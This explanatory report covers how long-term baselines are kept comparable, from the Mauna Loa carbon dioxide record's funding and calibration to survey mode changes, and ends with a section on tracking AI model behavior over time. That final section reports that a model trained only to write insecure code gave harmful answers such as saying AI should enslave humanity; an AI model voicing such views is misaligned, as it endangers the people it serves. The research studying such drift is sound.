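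The colleges that got Facebook early were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health, but that alone would not bias the result if trends at early and late colleges were parallel. The survey began years before Facebook, so the economists could check, and they found no sign that the groups had been diverging. The survey never asked about social media, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including the roughly 15% of students who had not joined. This is an advantage when studying a technology that also affects people who don't use it. But the result applies to Facebook as it was in 2004–2006, and the designers heavily revised the survey after spring 2008, which limits comparisons with later years.

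The study needed a survey that asked the same questions over time and a record of when the technology arrived. Many surveys of health, work and schooling already run every year, so for AI the arrival dates may be harder to find. A university that gives all its students a chatbot subscription, or an employer that installs an AI agent, could easily publish the date and the version. Researchers could then use those dates to study AI's effects with surveys that don't ask about AI.

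### Which baselines cannot wait

The ice core, otter and Facebook examples suggest that a baseline can probably wait if the past state leaves a durable trace, the trace stays the same when the thing being studied changes, and researchers can calibrate the trace against a direct measurement.

| | Durable trace | Unaltered by AI | Can be calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Yes, in archives | Yes, in dated copies | Yes, against text of known origin |
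| Payroll records | Yes, if employers keep them | Mostly | Yes, against tax data and surveys |
| Unaided skill | Only old tests and scripts | Not in work done since AI tools spread | Only if the test conditions are known |
| Private habits | Fragments | Often not | Rarely |
| Trust | Only answers to past surveys | Not in people's memories | Only where an old survey exists |

Published text is the best source for reconstructing a missing baseline, because archives of text from before 2022 already exist. Payroll records are nearly as good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could study the hiring of young workers years after the fact because ADP had kept its records. But a payroll record shows a person's job title and pay, not the tasks they did. If a "junior analyst" wrote reports in 2022 and checks a chatbot's reports in 2026, the record shows the same title in both years.

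Skill is harder to recover. Essays written at home in 2026 may survive for decades, but nobody will know how much of each a chatbot wrote. Essays from supervised exams are much better evidence if the exam conditions are on record, because examiners in 2030 could mark old and new essays together without knowing which are which.

Search histories preserve a small part of people's private habits, such as how long they struggle with a problem before asking for help, and whom they ask. Those records can also mislead, because someone who starts putting questions to a chatbot instead of a search engine will leave fewer searches, even if they are just as curious as before. Researchers need to ask people directly about such habits while they still have them.

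Trust leaves hardly any trace outside surveys. In 2030, researchers could ask people how much they had trusted photographs in 2026, but people forget, and later events might color their memories. Pollsters have asked about trust in the press and the government for decades, so those baselines exist, and the urgent questions are about kinds of trust that no survey has covered yet.

Researchers should therefore measure skill, habits and trust before text and payrolls, but only where someone is likely to need the answer. When a good trace will survive, measuring now only improves on what they could reconstruct later, but without one they would lose the whole baseline by waiting.

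### Choosing the reference year

Even with a complete record, someone has to decide which year counts as "before". NOAA's greenhouse gas index compares the warming influence of long-lived gases in each year with their influence in 1990. The agency chose 1990 because it was the baseline year for the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate agreement. Nothing special happened in the atmosphere that year. The index stood at 1.56 in 2025, meaning that the influence had grown by 56%, but NOAA publishes the figures for every year since 1979, so anyone can choose another starting point:

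| Reference year | Warming influence then (watts per square meter) | 2025 value relative to that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 1990 | 2.30 | 1.56 |
| 2000 | 2.62 | 1.37 |

The influence in 2025 was 3.59 watts per square meter whichever reference year the reader picks for the index, because NOAA always measures it against the atmosphere of 1750. The reference year can't be 1750, because the index divides by the influence in that year, which is zero by definition.

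The choice of reference year can still have large practical consequences. Russia agreed at Kyoto to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, but they had already fallen sharply when Soviet industry collapsed, so it had to do almost nothing to meet the target. For a quantity that rises and falls, the reference year can even determine whether there was a change. At Firm B in the first section's table, young people's share of new hires in 2025 was eight points higher than in 2018 but the same as in 2022.

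The choice of reference period could also affect estimates of how AI changes hiring. Technology firms hired unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, so an analyst who starts from those years will find a steeper fall in hiring than one who starts from 2019. An average over several years is less sensitive to a single boom or slump. Researchers should choose the reference period and publish their reasons before they see the results, so that they can't pick the year that suits their argument. They should also publish the figure for every year, as NOAA does, so that readers can use a different reference period if they prefer.

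## How long environmental records were started and paid for

People can use almost any year since 1958 as a reference year for carbon dioxide because scientists have measured it on Mauna Loa for nearly all that time. A short research campaign paid for the start of the record, and the scientists in charge have spent much of the time since then looking for more funding.

### How the Mauna Loa record began

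In the 1950s, Charles David Keeling was studying carbon in river water at the California Institute of Technology, which required him to measure carbon dioxide in air. Other scientists had reported levels that varied widely with place and time, but Keeling found that air far from forests and cities nearly always contained about 310 parts per million. The Scripps CO2 Program's *Keeling Curve Lessons*, a history by the group that continues his measurements, notes that the earlier scientists had used considerably less accurate methods. Much of the variation they reported was probably measurement error.

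The next question was whether this background level stayed the same. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau suggested measuring it continually at a new station on Mauna Loa. Roger Revelle of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California preferred large surveys of the air and ocean every ten years or so. Keeling took a job with Revelle but stayed in close contact with Wexler, and managed to set up the Mauna Loa measurements from Scripps.

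*Counting his years in CO2* (Viste, 2026) describes the station as remote, 3,394 meters above sea level, where the air flowed freely. Choosing it was still a gamble. *Happy Birthday to the Keeling Curve* (Inkstain, 2008) quotes an article in which Keeling's son Ralph recalled that the existing data gave reason to doubt whether an instrument in one place could produce a meaningful record.

Revelle's surveys would have covered far more of the planet than one mountain does, but they could easily have missed the trend. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa is about 6 parts per million lower in early autumn than in May, and its annual average rose by about 8 parts per million in the first ten years. A survey there in May 1958 and another in October 1968 would have found a rise of only about 3 parts per million. Surveying in the same month each time would have avoided the error, but nobody knew how large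 the seasonal cycle was until Keeling measured it.

The money came from the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) describes it as an effort by 67 countries to measure every physical attribute of the Earth they could. As part of the campaign, the Weather Bureau paid Ralph Keeling's father to monitor carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa and the South Pole. Ralph Keeling, a coauthor of the article, now runs the Scripps program. The first reading at Mauna Loa was 313 parts per million. *Earth monitoring* (Nisbet, 2007) gives 316 for March 1958, probably because that figure is a monthly average.

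The seasonal cycle appeared first. The carbon dioxide concentration fell during the northern summer, when plants take up the gas, and rose again in winter. The cycle repeated in 1959 with a higher average, and the average rose again in 1960. Keeling published both the seasonal cycle and the yearly rise in 1960, according to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *The History of the Keeling Curve*.

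By then, carbon dioxide was already more than 10% above its level before 1850, so the record had missed the first century of the rise. It was still worth starting, and ice cores later supplied measurements for the earlier years.

### Four decades of short grants

A campaign can pay for instruments and a first year of readings, but its funding is temporary. In 1963, federal budget cuts at the Weather Bureau threatened research at the Mauna Loa observatory, and in 1964 the carbon dioxide measurements stopped for a time. The American Institute of Physics' *The Discovery of Global Warming* (2009) attributes the gap to problems that better funding could have prevented. Keeling saved the program by appealing to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Maunaloa research station, vital to global CO2 data, could close* (2025),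 he later wrote that funders give long environmental series "no particular priority", although such series are valuable mainly because they are unbroken.

Keeling then kept the record going on short grants until he died in 2005. The program's sponsors have included NSF, the US Department of Energy, United Nations bodies, an electricity industry research institute and the oil company BP. With so many sponsors, the program could survive when one lost interest, but each could set its own conditions. An NSF manager once demanded two discoveries a year from the record in return for continued funding.

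The program did make discoveries, but no one could have scheduled them. In 1995 and 1996, Keeling and his colleagues reported that land in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was absorbing more carbon than expected and that the growing season there had lengthened. The Scripps CO2 Program considers access to the longest records a key factor in both findings. If a manager had ended the program in, say, 1985 for missing its quota, both would have been lost.

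A greater danger in the 1970s and 1980s came from officials at NSF and NOAA, who tried to transfer all responsibility for global carbon dioxide measurements to NOAA. By the early 1980s, the Department of Energy was working with them, although it also provided the money that rescued the Scripps program. The officials had a reasonable case, because NOAA was building a larger network and two sets of measurements on one mountain can look like waste. Keeling replied that nobody could guarantee NOAA's program would never run into trouble.

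According to the Scripps CO2 Program, Keeling found it easier to win favorable reviews from other scientists than to keep his funding as the agencies' priorities changed. The program also concludes that closer coordination between agencies does not necessarily help, because if they all agree that one of them should do the work, a scientist whom that agency rejects has no other agency to ask.

### The 2013 crisis

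Ralph Keeling took over the carbon dioxide program in 2005. Until about 2010, he received around $700,000 a year for it from NSF and the Department of Energy. Then NSF stopped paying, and he cut staff to keep the program going on about $350,000. In November 2013, Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* reported that he was running it on spare funds while he waited for a decision on another grant.

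He looked for help in several places:

- **The public.** An online appeal that began in July 2013 raised about $20,000, or three weeks of the reduced budget. It helped to pay staff during some lean months, according to Scientific American's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation*.
- **NOAA.** Its monitoring division had lost 12% of its budget since 2011 and had stopped monitoring at ten sites. The division's director also said that taking over the Scripps stations would defeat the purpose of having two independent networks.
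- **Business.** Earth Networks, a company that monitors the atmosphere, supplied a sensor at Mauna Loa. In 2011 it had announced a network of 100 greenhouse gas stations, but two years later it had 25 and almost no customers.
- **Foundations.** Keeling expected a private donor to want evidence of stable government support first, which was exactly what he lacked.

The Scripps record had come close to ending for lack of a few hundred thousand dollars a year when the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt gave $500,000 over five years in September 2014. The gift came to $100,000 a year, less than a third of the reduced budget, and the Scripps team planned to use it to work through a backlog of air samples.

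### NOAA under threat

The Schmidts' support has continued. Monroe's *The Keeling Curve*, the record's official website, lists the charity Schmidt Sciences as the current supporter of the Scripps measurements at Mauna Loa, with additional help from Earth Networks. But a private grant for the measurements would not replace everything NOAA provides. The agency runs the observatory, and in 2025 Morgan and Keeling wrote that it also gave their program an annual grant, collected samples for it and maintained buildings at remote sites.

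On June 30, 2025, the Trump administration published a budget proposal with no money for NOAA's climate research, and Eos reported that Mauna Loa would lose its funding. Congress refused to close NOAA's research office. The administration tried again the next year, proposing to cut NOAA by 26%, close the research office and end funding for Mauna Loa. NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told a congressional hearing that the agency would move much of its internal research to other offices and that the cuts would mainly affect outside researchers. But Medill News Service reported that the proposal threatened the whole greenhouse gas network. That April, a pause in federal grants had already led to staff furloughs at the Colorado laboratory that analyzes the network's air samples.

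In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft budget that again rejected the closure of the research office and kept NOAA's funding roughly level. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the total for NOAA at $6.2 billion. The full Senate, the House and the president still had to approve the draft (Gerard 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The fiscal year had started in October, so NOAA was already more than a month into it without a final budget.

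The record is still in use. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, published its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027* that same November. But the record is more at risk than it was in 1963, when NSF could step in. Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that this time NSF, NOAA and NASA all faced cuts at once. His father's argument for a second program has held up well, but both programs depend on an observatory that NOAA runs.

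Other records have nearly been lost. *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation's coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported in early June 2026 that the administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors. Congress had rescued the network by the end of the month, according to *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not* (Mulkey, 2026). Even when funding is restored, any readings missed in the meantime can't be recovered.

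### Why monitoring is hard to fund

Most funders want to support something new, but a monitoring program is by definition a continuation. The physicist Will Happer, who believes that more carbon dioxide is good for the world, shares the Keelings' complaint. In a 2017 conversation that Revkin reproduces in *A Vital Challenge*, Happer said that members of Congress respond to requests for long-term records by asking, "Aren't you finished yet?"

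A record also takes a long time to become valuable. By the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues, a trend estimated from five years of data has about 15 times the error of one estimated from thirty years, other things being equal. A funder who reviews a program after its first five-year grant therefore sees it when its record is least useful. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, for example, there were large swings in how much carbon dioxide the planet absorbed. Scientists could compare the swings with thirty years of data, and Nisbet thinks the swings might have looked very different against only fifteen.

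The delay is hard on careers too. Nisbet calls monitoring "science's Cinderella, unloved and poorly paid", and notes that even Keeling's 1960 paper gathered citations slowly. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 researchers worldwide make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and say that few graduate students want to learn how.

The benefits, meanwhile, are shared among countries. Suppose a station costs $1 million a year and is worth $200,000 a year to each of 20 countries. Together they gain $4 million a year, but a country that paid the whole bill would lose $800,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. When Nisbet was writing in 2007, Britain did not fund any atmospheric carbon dioxide monitoring. The European Union paid for measurements in Britain, and the United States collected air from remote British islands. Records that depend on another country's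 funding can end abruptly. A series on the Indian coast that tracked air carried by the monsoon ended when Australia cut its program.

Morgan and Keeling say the fame of the Mauna Loa record can make these problems worse. Governments organize environmental programs by region and discipline, such as the Arctic or water quality, and the two scientists have had increasing difficulty finding a sponsor who accepts responsibility for measurements of the Earth as a whole. Records of how AI affects a society could easily have the same trouble, because they would span the work of labor, education and media agencies.

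### Other ways of paying

An endowment removes the need to keep reapplying for funding. John Bennet Lawes, who made his fortune from fertilizer, began field experiments at Rothamsted in England in 1843 and later endowed them with £100,000. Some are still running, although public grants now pay much of the cost. To cover its reduced budget of $350,000 a year, the Scripps program would have needed an endowment of $8.75 million, assuming it spent 4% of the endowment each year. That is a lot to raise at once for a program whose public appeal brought in $20,000, but it is small compared with the $386 million ocean network.

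A record can also survive if a new organization takes it over. The Continuous Plankton Recorder, a device that ships have towed since 1931 to sample plankton, nearly went out of use in the 1980s when public funding was ending. A new charity took over the survey and found sponsors in several countries.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a dedicated program, the Long Term Ecological Research network, which had 28 sites in 2020. Its sites do not have to compete with short projects, but they still have to satisfy NSF. Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2020), in *What Drives Declining Support for Long-Term Ecological Research?*, report that since 2010 NSF had put 11 sites on probation and closed 4 others. Some of those decisions may have been right, since a funder has to be able to end poor work. But NSF funding for long-term ecological research also fell by about 60% over a dozen years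 early this century, while its funding for short-term ecological research rose by about 70%.

Ralph Keeling started the Keeling Curve Foundation in 2022 to build support for long environmental records of all kinds. According to the Del Mar Sandpiper's *Flatten the Curve*, it runs public lectures and created an annual award for scientists whose long-term observations have gone unrecognized. These activities may help with the lack of prestige that Nisbet complained of, and perhaps attract younger scientists, but they do not pay for instruments.

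### Is it science, and is it useful?

Some scientists regard monitoring as unfocused data gathering, with no hypothesis to test and no point at which it is complete. Lovett and colleagues (2007), in *Who needs environmental monitoring?*, accepted that some programs deserve this criticism. They recommended designing each program around a clear question and continuing to examine the data, instead of storing readings in the hope that someone will use them. Keeling worked this way, starting with a question about how stable the background level of carbon dioxide was. Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record*, conclude from his career that separating research from "routine" measurement is not very useful.

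A long study can produce important findings that its opening question did not anticipate. Vucetich and colleagues describe six decades of research on the wolves and moose of Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Two of the more important findings came from chance events, the arrival of a wolf from outside and the accidental introduction of a dog disease. Researchers could learn from the disease because they had data from a couple of decades before and after it. Vucetich and colleagues also warn that persistence alone isn't enough. They write that they could monitor the birds in their neighborhood woods for decades with excellent methods and still learn far less than biologists have from the finches of the Galápagos.

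The best evidence on the usefulness of long-term research comes from Hughes and colleagues (2017), as summarized by Vucetich and colleagues. Reports by the US National Research Council, which are especially influential in policy, relied more on long-term research than the scientific literature as a whole did. In a survey, the reports' writers confirmed that they did this deliberately because they considered long-term studies especially valuable for policy. The most cited journals also published a larger share of long-term work.

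This evidence is stronger support for long studies that succeed than for starting new ones. A weak program tends to lose its funding early, before it counts as long-term, so the comparison probably leaves out many of the failures. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of the policies that resulted. Vucetich and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,179 ecologists, in which almost 80% said long-term experiments had contributed "a great deal" to their field. They take this as a sign that support extends beyond those who benefit, but 60% of the respondents said they took part in long-term research themselves.

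## How a long record stays comparable when its instruments change

The Mauna Loa record has outlasted its instruments, so the people who maintain it have had to replace analyzers and reference gases without letting the replacements look like changes in the air. They do this with a calibration system that goes back to Charles David Keeling.

The type of carbon dioxide analyzer long used there shines infrared light through a small cell of air. The gas absorbs some of the light, and a detector turns the rest into a voltage. The voltage alone does not give the concentration, because it also depends on the temperature and pressure in the cell. The analyzer can only compare gases, so the operators need air whose carbon dioxide content they already know.

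*How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) describes how NOAA calibrated its analyzer. Every hour, three reference gases flowed through the analyzer for five minutes each. In one example, they contained 370.50, 379.93 and 389.72 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. NOAA fitted a curve to the analyzer's voltages for the three gases and used it to convert the voltage for outside air into a concentration.

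If a reference gas has the wrong value, the readings based on it will be wrong too. To catch this, the station ran a "target gas" every 25 hours. The staff knew its content, but the system measured it like any unknown sample, so a wrong result exposed a fault. The 25-hour interval moved the check an hour later each day, so it eventually covered every time of day.

### The calibration chain

The known values ultimately come from a manometer, an apparatus that measures gas pressure. Staff at NOAA fill a vessel of about 6 liters with dry air from a cylinder and record its pressure and temperature. They freeze out the carbon dioxide with liquid nitrogen, move it to a vessel of about 7 milliliters, let it warm up and measure again. The number of molecules in a gas is nearly proportional to pressure times volume divided by temperature, so the carbon dioxide's share of the air is approximately:

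*x* ≈ (*P*₂ × *V*₂ / *T*₂) / (*P*₁ × *V*₁ / *T*₁)

Here 1 stands for the air in the large vessel and 2 for the carbon dioxide in the small one. At 400 ppm, the pressure of the carbon dioxide in the small vessel is about a third of the air's original pressure, which is easy to measure precisely. The method uses vessels of known relative size, along with gauges and thermometers that accredited laboratories have checked against national standards, so it needs no reference gas.

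One round of these measurements takes two to three months, and NOAA has thousands of cylinders to calibrate. It therefore uses the manometer only for a small set of primary cylinders and calibrates the rest through a chain of comparisons that starts with those.

| Level | How it gets its values | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Manometer | Pressure, temperature and volume | A drift that all the cylinders share |
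| 19 primary cylinders | Repeated manometer measurements, every two or three years | Errors in a single manometer run, or the loss of one cylinder |
| Secondary cylinders | Comparison with primaries | Using up the primaries |
| Tertiary cylinders, which go to stations and other laboratories | Comparison with secondaries | Differences between stations that come only from their reference gases |
| Field analyzer | Frequent comparison with tertiaries | Changes in the analyzer's response |

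The air in a cylinder can also change, especially when the cylinder is nearly empty. NOAA therefore recalls cylinders for a second calibration while about 20% of the air remains. If the value has drifted, staff can correct the station's past readings because they have kept the original voltages. The manometer at the top of the calibration chain can't reliably detect a drift in a primary cylinder of less than about 0.08 ppm per decade, but this error is small compared with the rise in atmospheric CO2 of more than 20 ppm per decade.

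### The 2021 revision

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather and climate, uses a single carbon dioxide scale for its global network. NOAA has maintained it since 1995. In February 2021, NOAA replaced the scale it had used since 2007 with one that gives values about 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm. *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration scale* (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021) reports two errors in the manometer results behind the old scale.

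One error was in the computer code. Carbon dioxide molecules attract each other slightly, so a gas at a given pressure contains slightly more molecules than the simple formula gives. This effect is weaker at higher temperatures. The code corrected for it as if the gas were at 320 kelvins instead of 310, so the correction was too small and the result was about 0.03 ppm too low.

The other error was in the apparatus, where carbon dioxide was probably soaking into the rubber O-rings that sealed the small vessel. In one typical run, the reading fell by 0.0074 ppm a minute, and about 19.5 minutes passed before the measurement, so the loss came to 0.14 ppm. Together the two errors account for about 0.17 ppm. The remaining 0.01 ppm or so arises as the values pass down the chain.

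The correction for the O-rings assumes that the gas escaped at a steady rate. Separate experiments with pure carbon dioxide suggested a faster loss at the start, which would make the correction about 0.2 ppm too small. But the steady-loss correction looks about right when NOAA's scale is compared with an independent one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes its own scale by weighing gases instead of measuring their pressure. Based on 30 cylinders exchanged in 2010, NOAA's old scale was 0.19 ppm lower than NIST's. With the new scale, the average difference is zero, to within 0.03 ppm.

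Adding 0.18 ppm to every old reading would have been wrong, partly because the difference between the scales depends on the concentration. The old scale also contained mistakes that affected only some cylinders or dates. A lookup table listed one primary cylinder at 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64. From January 2008 to September 2009, NOAA used a secondary cylinder whose concentration was drifting upward by about 0.1 ppm a year, but did not update its assigned value, so the cylinders calibrated with it got values that were too low.

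NOAA therefore told laboratories to look up the corrected history of each cylinder and recalculate their records from the raw data. For those that couldn't, it supplied a conversion formula:

new value = 1.00079 × old value − 0.142 ppm

The formula is accurate to within 0.05 ppm for 94% of tertiary cylinders between 320 and 460 ppm. But it doesn't remove the old mistakes, and in some years it would have left errors of up to 0.09 ppm in NOAA's own station records. NOAA could correct the scale itself only because it had kept the manometer's raw pressures and temperatures. Hall and colleagues recovered 93% of the original records, going back to 1996.

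NOAA also asked laboratories to keep each record on one clearly labeled scale. Suppose the true concentration rises from 400.00 ppm one year to 402.50 ppm the next, and a laboratory switches scales in between without converting the first value. The first year's value is 399.82 ppm on the old scale and the second year's is 402.50 ppm on the new one, so growth appears to be 2.68 ppm instead of 2.50 ppm, about 7% too high. Over ten years of similar growth, the same mistake would overstate the total increase by only 0.7%.

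Mixed scales can cause more serious errors when scientists compare stations, because they use small differences between sites to estimate where carbon dioxide enters and leaves the atmosphere. WMO wants measurements in the northern hemisphere to agree to within 0.1 ppm. If two stations with identical air used different scales, scientists could mistake the 0.18 ppm gap for a source of carbon dioxide near one of them.

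### Rules for changing an instrument

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), an international program that coordinates climate measurements, has drawn ten principles from this kind of experience. Governments adopted the original list in short form in 1999, and GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* gives the 2024 revision. Four of the principles are especially useful for keeping a record comparable.

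GCOS asks operators to assess the effect of a change before they make it. Otherwise, they may scrap the old instrument before discovering that the new one reads differently.

They should also run the old and new systems side by side for long enough to measure the difference between them. Without an overlap, nobody can tell a real change from a difference between the instruments. NOAA ran both systems for about 12 months when it switched from infrared analyzers to laser instruments for comparing its cylinders in 2016. The two systems disagreed by an amount that depended on the concentration. Most of the disagreement disappeared when Hall and colleagues recalculated the results on the new scale, so the overlap had helped to expose an error that was apparently in the values of the primary cylinders.

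The third principle is to treat metadata as carefully as the data. Before 2007, NOAA did not rigorously document how it put its scales into use, including how it adopted Scripps's revisions. Laboratories that can't recalculate their old results therefore have trouble working out how those results relate to the current scale.

Finally, operators should routinely check whether a series is homogeneous, meaning free of jumps and drifts caused by the method. The secondary cylinder that drifted in 2008 and 2009 affected about 600 analyses, but it would have affected only a few calibrations if somebody had found the error within a month.

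### Two programs on one mountain

Tans and Thoning call calibration "necessary, but not sufficient". A leaking pipe or a faulty dryer can change the air before it reaches the analyzer, and calibrating with perfect reference gases will not reveal that. NOAA therefore also collects air in glass flasks on the observatory roof and analyzes it in Colorado. If the flasks and the analyzer disagree for months, something is wrong with one of them.

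The Scripps measurements provide a broader check. NOAA has run its own series at Mauna Loa in parallel with the Scripps series since May 1974. Scripps uses its own manometer and scale, a different type of analyzer, and its own rules for excluding air affected by local plants or volcanic gas. From 1974 to 2004, the monthly averages of the two programs differed by only 0.04 ppm on average.

That agreement is good evidence against leaks, faulty analyzers and badly chosen data. It is weaker evidence that the scale was right, because the programs were not fully independent. NOAA acknowledges that until 1995 its data depended wholly or partly on reference gases whose values came from Scripps. For about two-thirds of the comparison, an error in the Scripps scale could have affected both series without creating a gap between them. Only comparison with an outside scale, made by a different method,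 clearly showed that NOAA's scale was low.

When two measurements disagree, investigators need a third measurement or a physical explanation to tell which is wrong. Both programs also revise their own past values. Scripps moved to an updated scale of its own in the same month as NOAA's revision. According to the Scripps CO2 Program's *Atmospheric CO2 Data*, the change lowered recent readings from its Mauna Loa analyzer by 0.08 ppm and raised its flask results by 0.24 ppm.

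Keeling's second program may protect the record if the first loses its funding, but it offers little protection against local disasters. When lava cut off the observatory's road and power, both programs stopped measuring there until NOAA staff installed solar panels in 2023.

### Surveys have the same problem

Social scientists have a rule, associated with the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, that measuring change requires keeping the measure the same. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. *The Laws of Studying Societal Change* (Smith, 2005) describes an international survey in which one country's version lost the last item of a list because someone copied it from A4 paper onto a shorter American page.

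Asking identical questions does not keep survey results comparable if researchers classify the answers differently. Duncan and his colleagues compared answers that Detroit residents had given in their own words in 1955 and 1971, and at first found large shifts in opinion. The shifts disappeared when the 1971 staff reclassified the 1955 answers. Like the laboratories that recalculated their carbon dioxide records, the researchers could correct the error only because somebody had kept the raw data.

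A change in a question's layout may be enough to distort a trend. Australia's census listed "no religion" last among the answers in 2011 and first in 2016, and the share choosing it rose from 24% to 33%. Hackett and Conrad (2026) point out in *Changing survey measures and measuring change* that surveys that kept the same question found a rise of only about three points over that period. The new layout may therefore explain much of the census's nine-point rise, though the census and the surveys also differ in other ways.

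The General Social Survey (GSS) is one of the most important records of American opinion. Marsden, Smith and Hout (2020), in *Tracking US Social Change Over a Half-Century*, explain that it has repeated a core of questions word for word since 1972, mostly in face-to-face interviews. The pandemic made such interviews unsafe, so the 2021 survey sent people letters asking them to answer online. NORC's *2021 GSS (Cross-section Study) Documentation and Public Use File Codebook* (2021) lists what else changed:

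- The response rate fell from well above 50% to 17%.
- Interviewers used to list the adults in a household and pick one at random. Now the household itself had to identify the adult with the most recent birthday.
- Staff reworded many questions to suit a screen.
- Interviewers had been able to record "don't know" for any question, but the online form did not offer it for questions of opinion.

The share of respondents with no religion rose by five points between 2018 and 2021. Some of the rise may be real, but Hackett and Conrad note that religious Americans may have been less willing to take the survey online. NORC adjusted the results to match the population by age, sex, education, region, race and ethnicity. That adjustment can correct for having too few older respondents, but not for having too few churchgoers among them.

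People may also answer differently when no interviewer is listening. Pew Research Center (2021) attributes part of the gap between its telephone and online results on religion to people wanting to present themselves well to an interviewer. The 2021 GSS changed both who answered and how they answered, during what the sociologist Michael Hout described to ChurchLeaders as a "moment of great change." Its results alone therefore can't separate the effects of those two changes from each other or from a real change in belief.

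### Repairing the break

In 2022, NORC divided the sample for its General Social Survey (GSS) into two groups. It approached one group in person first and offered the web to those who did not respond. The other group was offered the web first, then approached in person. *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* reviewed 163 questions and classed 23 as likely to get different answers depending on how people took the survey. For example, online respondents expressed less confidence in medicine, education and Congress. But people partly chose how to respond, so these differences do not come only from the survey method.

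*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* examined 143 attitude questions in the 2022 and 2024 surveys. On 70% of them, interviews in person or by phone gave results closer to those of 2016–2018 than online answers did. This suggests that interviews continue the old series better, but it doesn't prove that they are more accurate, since opinions may have changed after 2018. The 2021 survey remains the hardest to connect to the earlier ones because it had no face-to-face group.

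NAEP, the US national school testing program, had a similar break in 1986, when reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell unexpectedly. Officials withheld the results and gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions to pupils in 1988. Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that they concluded the fall probably came from asking the old questions in a different context. When officials changed the long-running version of the tests in 2004, they planned an overlap from the start. According to NAEP, about 14,000 students in each subject took the old version while others took the new one.

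An overlap needs many people to give a precise estimate. Suppose a survey randomly gives 1,000 people the old wording of a question and 1,000 the new, and 30% agree with the old wording and 34% with the new. The estimated effect of the wording is four points, with a 95% margin of error of about four points. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 1.3 points. Any remaining error affects every later comparison between the old series and the new one, and researchers can't reduce it after they drop the old wording.

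### When an unchanged question changes its meaning

Keeping a question's wording unchanged can also ruin a series. In 1954, the pollster Gallup asked Americans which city had the "gayest night life", but the usual meaning of "gay" has since changed. In 1937, it asked whether people preferred to get national news from a newspaper or the radio. Those were the main sources at the time, but by the 1950s the question left out television. The General Social Survey used to ask about spending to "halt the rising crime rate" even in years when crime was falling.

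Smith accepts the objection and adds a second law: when an unchanged measure no longer measures the same thing, researchers should change it. But he says they should never simply replace the old question with a new one. They can give each version to a random half of the sample, or classify the same answers under both the old and new systems for a while, as the GSS did with occupations from 1988 to 1990. They can also add finer categories that analysts can later merge into the original ones.

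Smith thinks most questions do not need such treatment. Of ten basic background measures in the GSS, six stayed the same from 1972 to 2004. But he notes that new technology can make a question obsolete quickly, so questions about AI may be among the first to need replacing. Someone who says in 2026 that they "use AI" may mean a chatbot, but by 2030 the same words might cover their search engine, car and most of the software at work.

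Asking an old and a new question side by side in 2030 could show how people answer each one then, but not what the old one meant to people in 2026. Chemists can recheck a stored cylinder of air, and testers of AI systems can keep a frozen model, but survey researchers can't go back to respondents as they were in 2026. They could instead ask a few hundred people now to say in their own words what they count as AI, and keep the answers. Researchers in 2030 could then reclassify those answers, as Duncan's team did with the ones from Detroit.

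## Recording how a model behaves and detecting when it changes

A behavioral baseline for an AI model is a record of how the model answered known prompts under known conditions. Research on the subject largely began with *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the March and June versions were publicly identified as different. The 2023 study therefore could not show whether a version labeled as fixed stays the same.

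### What can change behind one model name

A model name usually refers to a whole service, and the provider can change other parts of that service without changing the weights.

| What can change | How it can affect the answers | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can shift behavior, even on unrelated subjects | Version label and, where possible, the weights |
| Numerical precision | Providers can round the weights to run the model more cheaply | Precision, software and hardware |
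| System prompt | The provider's instructions come before every conversation | Full text, if available |
| Reasoning settings | The model may reason at length, briefly or not at all before it answers | Setting requested and reasoning actually done |
| Safety filters | A separate system may block a request that the model would answer | Refusals and error messages |
| Tools | A model that can search the web may answer differently from one that can't | List of tools and what they returned |

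Changing a model's weights can alter behavior that the training didn't target. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity.

Chauvin and colleagues count three public incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

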